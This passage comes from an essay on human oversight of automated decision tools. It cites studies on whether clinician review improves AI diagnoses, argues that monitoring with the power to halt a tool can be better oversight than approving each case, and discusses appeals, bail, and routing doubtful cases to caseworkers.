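Human review can also make decisions worse. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed a study of melanoma diagnosis. Clinicians with AI did about eight points better than clinicians alone, but two points worse than the AI alone, or three points worse if the AI also gave explanations. The two-point gap could be chance. On a coding benchmark, however, people and an AI agent together passed 31% of tasks, compared with 19% for people alone and under 1% for the agent alone. An organisation has to compare the AI with and without a reviewer on its own task before it removes the reviewer.

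People can still oversee an openly binding tool. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that having to click "approve" on every case doesn't make someone an overseer, and that someone who watches the system and can step in may oversee it better. A person who reads weekly error reports and can halt the tool has more power over it than a clerk who signs 200 files a day.

The main loss is the chance that someone notices an unusual case before the decision takes effect. An appeal comes afterwards, and Green points out that it depends on people who may not know how to appeal. Most of the nursing-home patients in the inspector general's study never appealed, although those who did usually won. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore advises against judging an appeal process by the number of cases it receives. It recommends also testing whether people can use the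 process and whether someone new re-examines the case.

An organisation also cannot openly make a tool binding where the law gives the decision to a person, as it does in bail. A court that wants to keep its tool has to fund real review or show its judges less of the tool's output.

An organisation that is free to choose can apply the rule to clear cases and give the doubtful ones to people, as in the policy that Agarwal and colleagues found best. The caseworker with 100 files would still examine 20, but the office would take responsibility for the other 80 under its published rule, and she would no longer sign them unread. Claimants among those 80 whose circumstances are missing from the software's data would have to report them themselves.
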